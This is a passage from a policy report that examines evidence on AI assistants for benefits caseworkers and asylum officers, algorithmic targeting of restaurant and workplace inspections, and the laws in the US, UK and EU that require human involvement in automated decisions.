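The California caseworkers had much more to learn from their chatbot because they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on their own, whereas the Colorado adjudicators were relatively experienced specialists. In both studies, the largest gains seem to have come where people were weakest, on the hard questions in California and among the two adjudicators in Colorado.

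The tasks also differed. A caseworker in California who accepted a correct suggestion had finished the question, while an adjudicator in Colorado received a draft that still needed work and could be written in many acceptable ways. The quality of the help differed too. The adjudicators got whatever the model produced, while the caseworkers got correct answers that experts had selected for clarity.

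This difference between the tasks probably also explains the conflicting evidence on over-reliance. An experienced adjudicator can recognise a badly worded or irrelevant question, but a caseworker who doesn't know a SNAP rule can't tell from a confident explanation that the chatbot has got the rule wrong. Only Gosciak and colleagues deliberately gave people wrong advice, so only their study measures the effect of a definite mistake by an assistant.

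### Finding the relevant notes in a long file

Neither experiment involved reading a long case file, where a summary or search tool could save officers the most reading. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied such files with a Canadian child welfare agency. Each family has a plan with goals, such as getting treatment for addiction, and caseworkers write dozens of notes about what happens afterwards. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, to judge whether each note showed work towards a goal. One of them read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and answered the same question by hand.

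The model agreed with the researcher on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and 73% in the longest. Some agreement would happen by chance, so Moon and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.60 in cases lasting up to 145 days to 0.40 in those lasting 233 to 387 days, then rose to 0.47 in the longest cases.

The model missed 13 to 15% of the relevant notes regardless of case length, and it selected more irrelevant notes in longer cases. If a case of the second-longest kind had 60 notes, half of them relevant, the model would select about 40 at the measured error rates, including 14 irrelevant ones, and miss four relevant ones. The caseworker would read a third fewer notes, but one of the missed notes might be the most important.

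The model missed some relevant information because it lacked local knowledge. In one note, a parent was in a hospital identified only by its initials and was on a "Form 1". A caseworker would recognise this as relevant to a goal about mental health treatment, but the model did not. Other errors arose because the researchers had removed names to protect privacy, so the model often failed to identify which parent a note described.

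Other difficulties had little to do with the model. In some long cases, the plan had become out of date. For example, a goal might be for a parent to spend time with a child, but the parent has since been put under house arrest. A tool instructed to look only for progress towards the old goal would follow its instructions and skip the notes about the arrest.

The professionals could also disagree about what was relevant. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. Managers might consider her notes irrelevant because mediation wasn't her job, while frontline staff might count them as progress. So some of the model's recorded errors are cases where it disagreed with one careful reader's judgement.

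### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office piloted two assistants on real asylum cases between May and December 2024, and describes them in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One summarised interviews, and the other answered questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. The pilots did not involve benefits, but asylum officers read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, much as a disability adjudicator reads a long medical file.

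Officers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Both savings are much larger than in Colorado, but officers recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the participating offices by availability.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an officer saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute figure presumably leaves out the time they spent checking. Only 26 users answered a survey after the first phase. Six of them (23%) said they weren't fully confident in the remaining summaries, and just 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

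The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some officers said this limited the time they saved. References would make a false statement easier to catch, but they would help less when a summary omitted an applicant's most important sentence, because there would be no reference to follow.

The Home Office also rechecked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed with and without summaries. None of the officers it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. These results are reassuring about the summaries officers saw, but the specialists had already removed the ones they knew to be bad. A small recheck would also be unlikely to reveal rare omissions. If one summary in 100 left out a fact that would have changed the decision, there would be only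 about three such cases among the 334 in the pilot.

The specialists' check matters more if the Home Office uses the tool without it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools, report that officers don't have to check the output against the original source. They add that applicants, the people most likely to notice an omission, can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. The Home Office says an officer can't use a summary alone to decide a case. But an officer could follow that rule and still read the transcript less closely because she had read the summary first.

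It is unclear how widely officers use the summaries. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris said that all asylum decision-makers had access to the policy tool by November 2025 (*Asylum*, 2025). In a further answer on 20 April 2026, Norris said that the Home Office had not yet rolled out the summary tool (*Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen date its rollout to that month.

### Which findings depend on the model?

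All of these findings come from old models. The SNAP experiment used suggestions from models that OpenAI released in 2024. Colorado used a version of Meta's Llama 3, and the child welfare study used Llama 3.1, both released the same year. Both Llama models were small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers chose them partly because they could run them without sending confidential files to an outside company. Alsherif and Deen say that the asylum tools, piloted in 2024, use GPT-4o.

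A better model would probably produce fewer flawed asylum summaries, miss fewer relevant notes and answer more of Nava's questions correctly. It might also change the result in Colorado, because better drafts would need less editing. An agency shouldn't use these figures to predict how a current model would perform, and should test the model it plans to use.

Gosciak and colleagues decided when the chatbot would be wrong, so the caseworker responses they measured don't depend on model quality in the same way. Their finding that caseworkers often follow a plausible wrong answer, and reject many right ones, could still apply to a chatbot that makes very few mistakes. Caseworkers might respond differently if, for instance, they became more familiar with chatbots or could check quotations from the policy.

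As language models improve, their remaining mistakes may be harder for caseworkers to catch. Unaided caseworkers got 38% right on the questions for which the researchers used wrong suggestions, compared with 49% overall. This suggests that the models tended to go wrong on questions that people also found hard, although the way the researchers selected questions may explain some of the difference. If better models follow the same pattern, their errors will be on the questions where officers are least able to correct them.

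Even a better model can't summarise a fact that nobody recorded. An assistant that drafts questions could prompt an adjudicator to ask the hotel cleaner why she resigned, but only if her claim reaches an adjudicator before the rule engine refuses it.

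## Does automated targeting improve on inspectors' own judgement?

Inspectorates choose which premises to visit, and inspectors then decide what is wrong on site. A tool can help with the first decision because it can compare thousands of records at once. The second depends on what the inspector sees, smells and measures, and on what the cook tells her. She may be very good at judging a kitchen but poor at guessing which of 500 kitchens is the dirtiest. The first decision also limits the second, because she can't judge a kitchen that nobody sends her to, just as an adjudicator can't question a claimant whose claim the software has already refused.

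### Boston's restaurant lists

Boston has 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors, who each cover a ward for two years. They are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but reached only 40% of them. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) analysed a trial from February and March 2016 in which the city added computer-ranked restaurants to the inspectors' lists.

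For each two-week period, every inspector listed restaurants in her ward in the order she planned to visit them. Two algorithms then ranked restaurants in the same ward. The simple one used each restaurant's average number of past violations. The complex one was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and used Yelp reviews and ratings as well as past inspections. The city shuffled the top choices from all three rankings into one list and asked the inspector to work down it. It told inspectors that data had helped pick the extra restaurants, but didn't mention algorithms.

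The city gives a restaurant one point for a minor fault such as standing water, two for a critical violation such as fruit flies, and five for a fault likely to cause food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. These are the results for restaurants in the top 20 of at least one ranking:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
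| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of the three | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The restaurants chosen by the algorithms had over 70% more violation points than those chosen by the inspectors. The gap falls to about 60% if the inspectors get credit for restaurants that one of the algorithms also chose. The complex algorithm did no better than the simple one, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of up to about four points either way.

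The inspectors could skip any restaurant, and they were half as likely to visit one that only an algorithm had chosen. If they had made the same number of visits but spread them evenly across the lists, they would have found about 12% more violation points, assuming the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. Choosing only from the algorithms' top 20s would have raised the total by about 40%.

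### Did the inspectors have good reasons?

Inspectors most often gave distance as their reason for skipping restaurants chosen by an algorithm, but the skipped restaurant was often closer than the one they visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors were prioritising overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), similarly concludes that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other aims, without improving outcomes.

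The inspectors may have been following rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said inspectors were suspicious of older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants that only inspectors chose had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 years for the complex algorithm's.

The trial has a weakness that favours the algorithms, because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. An inspector may have recognised a well-run kitchen on the list and left it out for that reason. Inspectors visited 57 of the 205 restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen. For those 205 to be no worse on average than the inspectors' own choices, the 148 skipped ones would have needed an average of about 4.9 points:

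$$\frac{205 \times 6.8 - 57 \times 11.8}{148} \approx 4.9$$

This is well under half the average for the restaurants they visited. For the algorithms to have had no advantage, inspectors would have had to be very good at spotting clean restaurants on the algorithms' lists but much worse at finding dirty ones for their own. The algorithms therefore probably had an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the table suggests. The trial may also have understated how well inspectors can predict which restaurants are dirty, because the city asked them where they intended to go, and a sensible route includes some restaurants only because they are nearby.

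An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), reports that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to select restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and less likely to select chains. A city that wants to avoid concentrating inspections on immigrant-owned businesses would have to build that aim into the ranking, and might then find fewer violations.

Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to its old system. Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 inspection departments covering 37 American cities. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking, and those that had tried sophisticated methods had returned to simpler ones. All 29 let inspectors make the final choice. In one department with a ranking tool, 14 of 36 inspectors never used it. One manager defended this discretion by saying that restaurants near a baseball stadium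 may need more visits around the start of the season, when they get busy and are more likely to neglect hygiene. An average of past violations wouldn't reflect that, although a programmer could add the baseball schedule to the ranking.

### Chicago's seven days

Chicago's health department has used a model since 2015 to decide the order of its routine inspections. The model doesn't change how often inspectors visit a restaurant, and the official who draws up the schedule also considers expert knowledge and practical constraints. The city published the model's code and training data, which made possible the first independent analysis, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019).

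The city trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. Inspectors had found at least one critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard, in 14% of them. The city then used 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 to work out what would have happened if inspectors had visited the restaurants with the highest predicted risk first. They would have reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average, and would have reached 69% of them in the first half of the visits, compared with about half in a random order. The gain varied widely (the standard deviation was 25 days), and inspectors would have reached some of these restaurants later than they actually did.

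This simulation assumes that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day in the two months. That is plausible for a missing sink but less so for a fridge that fails in hot weather. Kannan and colleagues found that two common temperature-related violations were more frequent in summer.

They also looked for a gain in practice by comparing inspections before and after the city began using the model. If inspectors were finding hazards earlier, those who responded to complaints should have found critical violations no more often than before. Instead, violations became more common in both routine and complaint inspections. City staff said changes they had made after feedback from the state health department could explain this. So many things changed at once that the comparison can't show whether the model helped, and the seven-day gain has still been shown only in a simulation.

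### A score that depends on the last inspector

Chicago's model is a logistic regression, in which each fact about a restaurant multiplies the odds of a critical violation by a fixed amount. If a fact has coefficient $b$, it multiplies the odds by $e^b$. To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six colour-coded groups, and the model uses the group of the inspector who last visited the restaurant. These are some of the multipliers that follow from the published coefficients:

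| Fact about the restaurant | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Last inspector was in the "purple" group | 4.7 |
| Critical violation at the last inspection | 1.5 |
| Licence to serve alcohol | 1.5 |
| Licence more than four years old | 0.85 |
| Last inspector was in the "brown" group | 0.27 |

Suppose a restaurant whose last inspector was in the brown group has a 3% predicted chance of a critical violation. If the last inspection had found a critical violation, the prediction would be about 4.5%. If the inspector had instead been in the purple group and found nothing wrong, it would be 35%. The model therefore gives far more weight to who visited the restaurant than to what they found there. (It also treats an older licence as a sign of lower risk, the opposite of the Boston inspectors' rule of thumb.)

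Purple inspectors found critical violations in 41% of their inspections in the training data, and brown inspectors in only 2%. The two groups may have applied different standards, or the purple inspectors may have covered worse restaurants. In the test period, the model put all 99 restaurants last inspected by the purple group among the first 234 visits, and 43 of them had a critical violation. But if strict inspectors went back to the same restaurants, they would find this many violations even if the kitchens were no dirtier than average. The city could test this by assigning inspectors to restaurants at random for a few months and checking whether violation rates depended on the inspector or the restaurant.

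Kannan and colleagues recommended removing the inspector from the model, since a restaurant can't choose its inspector. This would be fairer, but the model would still use restaurants' past records, and a lenient inspector leaves a restaurant with a cleaner record than a strict one would. Boston's simple algorithm had less of this problem, because it ranked restaurants within a ward, and the same inspector usually covered the whole ward.

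Even inspectors who don't see the score may work out that a restaurant near the start of the schedule is high-risk and inspect it more closely. This would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

### Preventing harm

Finding more violations doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured injuries instead. They studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allocated some inspections at random, so they could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had left out by chance.

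Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time, so these workplaces were already dangerous.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have been nearly as effective.

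These two methods can give different results if the riskiest cases are not the ones where a visit does the most good, as may have happened in Colorado's child protection trial. The choice between them made little difference for OSHA. That is convenient because an agency can predict injuries from ordinary records, but needs something like a randomised programme to learn how many injuries a visit prevents.

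The estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't compare an algorithm with experienced inspectors' own choices of workplaces. OSHA also did not test the model by sending inspectors to the workplaces it would have chosen. In an opinion article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel argue that the agency should start using machine learning to decide which workplaces to inspect.

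### Discretion against chance in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested human choice more directly. The state's pollution regulator had too few inspectors for its factories and used its own judgement to decide where to send them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the experiment, describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 got an extra visit. Each plant was guaranteed one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

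In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied an experiment that more than doubled the number of inspections at treated plants by adding random visits, but only slightly improved compliance. To explain this, they examined how the regulator normally chose its targets. It visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

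The Gujarat study compared a regulator's choices with random selection, and it is strong evidence against replacing those choices with a lottery. Its results are broadly consistent with those from Boston, because a regulator can do far better than chance and still do worse than a good ranking. The Boston trial compared inspectors with algorithms but included no randomly chosen restaurants, so it can't show how much better than chance its inspectors were.

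Nobody tested an algorithm in Gujarat, and one might not have helped much. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and a model trained on that information would have had the same gaps. They estimated that better pollution monitoring would reduce emissions. Better monitoring would help whether an official or a model chose which plants to inspect.

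### Software during the visit

Much less research examines how tools affect what inspectors decide on site. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in autumn 2018, while it was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations, and the system produced a verdict from them on whether the business complied. The verdict could lead to a fine, and inspectors needed their supervisor's permission to depart from it.

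Of the 549 inspectors in the analysis, 82 used INSPECT. They described their enforcement style as somewhat more "legal" than the other inspectors did, meaning stricter about rules and more focused on sanctions. The difference was roughly a third of a point on a ten-point scale (p = 0.044). They also took more account of the views of colleagues and others (p = 0.065), which de Boer and Raaphorst had not expected. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they explained the rules or considered a business's circumstances.

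Inspectors with INSPECT felt they had slightly less discretion (p = 0.069), but this did not account for their stricter style. Having to record observations rule by rule may simply keep an inspector's attention on the rules. That could make inspections more consistent, which was one of the authority's aims, but inspectors could also more easily miss a cook's remark about a new supplier.

The survey is weak evidence about INSPECT's effects. The authority did not assign INSPECT at random, so its users may already have differed from other inspectors, and two of these three results miss the usual standard of statistical significance. The survey measured discretion by asking whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness, and this question didn't mention the software. The survey also relied on inspectors' descriptions of their own behaviour and can't show whether INSPECT's verdicts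 were right. The Dutch government stopped developing the system in April 2019 because of its cost and poor project management.

### Sites and hazards with no history

A ranking built on past inspections works badly for premises that have none. In Boston, the algorithms did not rank some restaurants that inspectors ranked highly, because the city had no inspection history or Yelp data for them. A tool that treated missing violation data as zero violations would be worse, because it would rank uninspected restaurants among the cleanest.

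New hazards cause a similar problem even at familiar sites. Chicago's model predicted whether an inspector would record at least one of 14 critical violations, all defined by the food code then in force. The city adopted a new code in July 2018. The first year under the new rules produced limited data, since inspectors visited some restaurants only once every year or two. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching old violation codes to new ones so that the city could keep using its older records. But if restaurants take up a new way of vacuum-packing fish that lets bacteria grow, there may be no matching violation code in the old records. Restaurants that use the method will look safe until an inspector notices and records the problem.

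The harm from this depends on what a low score leads to. In Chicago, a low-scoring restaurant waits longer for its routine visit, but an inspector still arrives eventually. The city also inspects newly opened businesses separately. If an inspectorate can reach only some of its premises and chooses them by score, the church hall with its two hundred elderly diners may never get a visit. Its record would then stay clean because of selective labels, since inspectors record violations only at the premises they visit.

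Information from outside the inspection system can help target inspections. Chicago also tried FINDER, which used Google search and location data to identify restaurants people had visited before looking up symptoms of food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found critical violations in 52% of the restaurants it flagged, compared with 23% in routine inspections. FINDER doesn't need inspection history, so it could pick up a new restaurant or an unfamiliar hazard. But it led to only 132 inspections, against 9,495 routine ones, and it works only after people have fallen ill.

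### Random visits and inspectors' choices

An inspectorate can look for what its ranking misses by reserving some visits for premises the ranking would leave out. It can choose some of these premises at random and let inspectors choose the others.

Suppose an inspectorate with 10,000 premises can make 1,000 visits a year, and normally visits the 1,000 with the highest scores. Among the other 9,000, 180 have started using the dangerous packing method. The ranking finds none of them. If the inspectorate instead sends 100 of its visits to low-scoring premises at random, each has a 2% chance of reaching one of the 180. The chance of finding at least one is

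$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If only 18 premises use the method, the chance that random visits find at least one of them falls to about 18%, so random visits are poor at finding rare hazards. Inspectors may do better if they have heard a chef mention the method or seen the new equipment delivered. If each visit they choose is five times as likely as a random one to reach such a place, 100 of their visits have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 18. Once a visit finds the problem, the inspectorate can warn its other inspectors and search for similar premises.

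Random visits also show how common faults are among premises scored as low-risk. Suppose the model predicts serious faults at 5% of these premises, and inspectors find them at 12 of the 100 they visit at random. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the model is probably underestimating the risk. Visits chosen by inspectors can't give this estimate, because inspectors pick places they suspect. But comparing random, inspector-chosen and model-chosen visits would show whether inspectors' suspicions were better than chance, and whether the model's ranking was better than either.

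A comparison between automated targeting and inspectors' own choices is fair only if inspectors apply the same standard everywhere. An inspector who chose a restaurant because she distrusted it may look harder for faults, so the inspectorate could send a colleague who doesn't know why it is on the list. Inspectors should also be able to describe hazards in their own words, since a checklist with no box for vacuum-packed fish could leave that hazard unrecorded.

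If 15% of the last 100 premises on the ranked list have serious faults, replacing those visits with random visits to premises where the rate is 5% would mean finding about ten fewer premises with serious faults a year. Gujarat's experience with random inspections is a good reason to keep the random share small. But without any random visits, an inspectorate would find it much harder to learn what its ranking misses. OSHA's random allocation allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel to measure how many injuries its inspections prevented.

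### Announced, but on what evidence?

Some regulators have begun using newer tools that have much less public evidence to support them. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, and announced that staff were already using it to identify high-priority inspection targets. The announcement included no comparison between Elsa's targets and those staff would have chosen without it.

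A language model could in principle read complaints and old inspection reports that a conventional score leaves out, and so detect a hazard that has no code yet. It could also miss a factory because nobody had written anything about it. The studies of restaurant rankings can't show which would happen more often, because the tools they examined calculated scores from structured records in a fixed way.

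In April 2026 iTnews reported on a risk engine at Australia's NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission, which regulates providers of disability support. The report describes the regulator's plans but doesn't establish that the engine finds dangerous providers better than the commission's staff do. If such a tool relies heavily on complaints and reported incidents, it could give a low risk score to a group home whose residents can't easily complain and whose managers don't report what goes wrong. The commission could check for this by making unannounced visits to a random sample of homes with low scores.

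## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

Governments regulate benefit decisions much more closely than the choice of premises to inspect. Refusing a claim can leave someone without rent money, whereas putting a restaurant on an inspection list takes nothing away from its owner. But laws that require a human in benefit decisions differ greatly in what they guarantee. Some require only an officer's signature. Others require that the officer be able to change the result, or have the training and information to do so, and some provide only for a human reviewer after the software has decided.

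### Hearings, reasons and fixed rules

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped people's welfare payments. Officials reviewed the case, sent the recipient a letter and allowed a written reply, but held a hearing only after the payments had ended. The court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for it. Recipients had to be able to speak in person and question the witnesses against them. The official deciding the case could not be the person who had made the original decision. That official had to rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and had to give reasons.

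Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited this right. The case concerned disability benefits that don't depend on need, and the court let the government stop them before a hearing. It told judges to weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The court added that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which can work against people with unusual cases. A judge who applied this rule literally might accept the invented tool because it decides 96.1% of claims correctly, even though it gets 40% of unusual claims wrong.

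Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) draw a more demanding conclusion from *Mathews* in *Evaluation as Due Process*. They argue that an agency can't weigh the risk of wrongly taking away a benefit unless it has measured that risk, so adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. The argument is sensible, but it is their reading of the case, not settled law. Such evaluation would also help people with unusual claims only if agencies measured the error rate for those claims separately.

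British claimants have a right to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. They must ask the DWP to reconsider before they can appeal, and Child Poverty Action Group gives the standard time limit for asking as one month. The explanation is most useful if it identifies the fact that decided the claim. If the DWP decides against the hotel cleaner because it believes she left her job voluntarily, but tells her only that she did not meet the conditions, she may spend the month collecting payslips instead of evidence about why she left.

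English common law also forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, which means tying it to a fixed rule. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry that could give grants for new equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry with many applications may adopt a policy, but it held that officials must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By the same reasoning, an agency can use a score as its starting point, but an officer with discretion can't ignore a relevant fact because the software has no field for it.

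This rule protects claimants only if legislation gives an official some discretion. A government can remove that discretion by writing the result into law, as Australia did for home-care funding. English courts can still intervene if the outcome is irrational, as they did in *Johnson*, the Universal Credit case about two paydays in one month. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records the minister's warning that a change would mean completely rebuilding the computer system. Lady Justice Rose did not accept this. She thought that writing such a program must already have been an exercise of "mind-boggling complexity".

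Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or a computer to make British benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. It doesn't require the officer to read the decisions. Counsel suggests that a fully automated process with little oversight might still breach the section, since nobody would really be taking responsibility. The magazine also quotes a minister as saying that DWP automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. They saved less than five minutes per claim, so much of the work was probably routine.

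### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. But the right has exceptions for consent, contracts, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Benefits agencies can use the last exception.

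A company that relies on consent or a contract to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the automation, Article 22 requires only that the legislation include "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. So it doesn't guarantee that a human will decide a benefit claim, and governments have some choice about which safeguards to offer instead.

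An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve whatever the software proposes. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Australia's home-care delegates cannot change the funding level, so an official in their position would fail this test.

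The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might not be able to get an explanation of the score from either company, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

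Under the judgment, an officer's signature is a weak defence for an agency whose officers nearly always follow a score. But the judgment gives no figure for how much reliance is too much. Officers may also agree with a score because it is usually right, so a court would need to know what they looked at and whether they could have decided otherwise.

It is also less clear how *SCHUFA* applies to fraud scores that only select claims for checking. A request for one more document may not affect the claimant seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The claimant has a much stronger argument if the agency stops payments during the check.

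### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about what human overseers need. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design such tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires agencies using these tools to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

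Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness alone won't give an officer the information she needs to spot a mistake. The Act sets no minimum time per case, although an agency that gave its officers six minutes for a complicated file would struggle to argue that it had supported them. The Act doesn't require a human to approve every benefit decision either, so an agency could have people monitor a tool and step in when necessary.

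Many of the tools that have caused the most harm would probably fall outside the EU AI Act. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and that exclusion seems to cover Robodebt's averaging and Universal Credit's monthly calculation. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ranking restaurants for inspection.

The duties for high-risk uses of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in service.

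### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the decision uses sensitive information, such as health records, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest.

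The change is smaller than it sounds for benefits, because legislation already authorised the DWP to decide claims by computer. The Data Protection Act 2018 also gave people a month to ask it to reconsider an automated decision or make a new one that did not rely on software alone.

The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

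A DWP caseworker who reviews a whole request for an advance, without seeing the model's score, is meaningfully involved, while someone who clicks "accept" on a list of results is not. HMRC's travel-data exercise would be harder to classify. Staff made each decision, but without the most useful check, so a court could reasonably ask whether they had enough information for their involvement to be meaningful.

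The Act's safeguards for automated decisions apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement. An agency that adds an officer to the process may therefore avoid the duty to offer human intervention later, even if the officer contributes very little. Claimants would keep their ordinary right to appeal against a benefit decision, but the incentive to add an officer for this reason gives some support to Green's warning that human oversight can make a poor tool look acceptable.

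### Decisions reserved for American civil servants

US federal law regulates how states hire the people who make these decisions. Since 1939 it has required states to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit, a rule adopted after reports that politicians were filling the offices with incompetent supporters. States must also use these civil servants, known as merit staff, to certify applicants for SNAP. Ho and colleagues trace how these rules came to govern software that Congress had not anticipated when it wrote them.

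Guidance from the Department of Labor in January 2021 allows only merit staff to advise unemployment insurance claimants on eligibility, analyse facts to decide a claim, make the decision, or directly supervise people doing these tasks. It also prohibits automated findings of fraud or overpayment, probably in response to failures like Michigan's. Read strictly, the guidance could prevent an assistant from analysing a claim even if an adjudicator made the final decision.

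But the department's 2012 handbook allows states to decide certain issues automatically from claimants' answers, as some do, if the facts lead to only one conclusion. Otherwise, an adjudicator must intervene. The hotel cleaner's claim would seem to meet the condition for an automatic decision, although her form leaves out the decisive fact.

For SNAP, the dispute is about what merit staff must do after software has prepared a case. The regulation allows only merit staff to conduct certification interviews and certify applicants. A study commissioned by the USDA Food and Nutrition Service interpreted this to mean that a worker must make the final decision on every case, while software may only "stage the case" by organising and editing information. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't contain the words "final decision".

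Even if the study is right, it does not settle how closely the worker must review the software's work. According to the Food and Nutrition Service's own summary, she must review any updates the software makes, but may not need to spend as much time on each task. The state saves little if she repeats the software's work, but if she reads only the prepared version, she may approve an application without seeing what the software left out. Guidance from January 2024 barely discusses merit staffing. It relies mainly on a different rule that requires states to report major changes, including a substantial increase in automation, but this duty to report does not limit the changes they can make.

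Ho and colleagues argue that this confusion forces states to choose between missing federal deadlines and risking a breach of the staffing rules. During the pandemic, some states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims. Their criticism is fair, although the staffing rules still protect claimants from political hiring and from contractors with no public duty. But the rules can't ensure that a properly hired civil servant has time to question the software.

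### South Africa's automated income checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income and no other grant. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and the agency often treated the results of automated checks as final. The checks covered government databases and applicants' bank accounts.

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. Suppose an unemployed woman receives R1,000 from her brother to buy their mother's medicine. The bank check would count the deposit as her income, and she would be refused the grant. The databases were also outdated and full of errors, so they probably listed some unemployed people as employed. Anyone who wanted to appeal also had to do so online.

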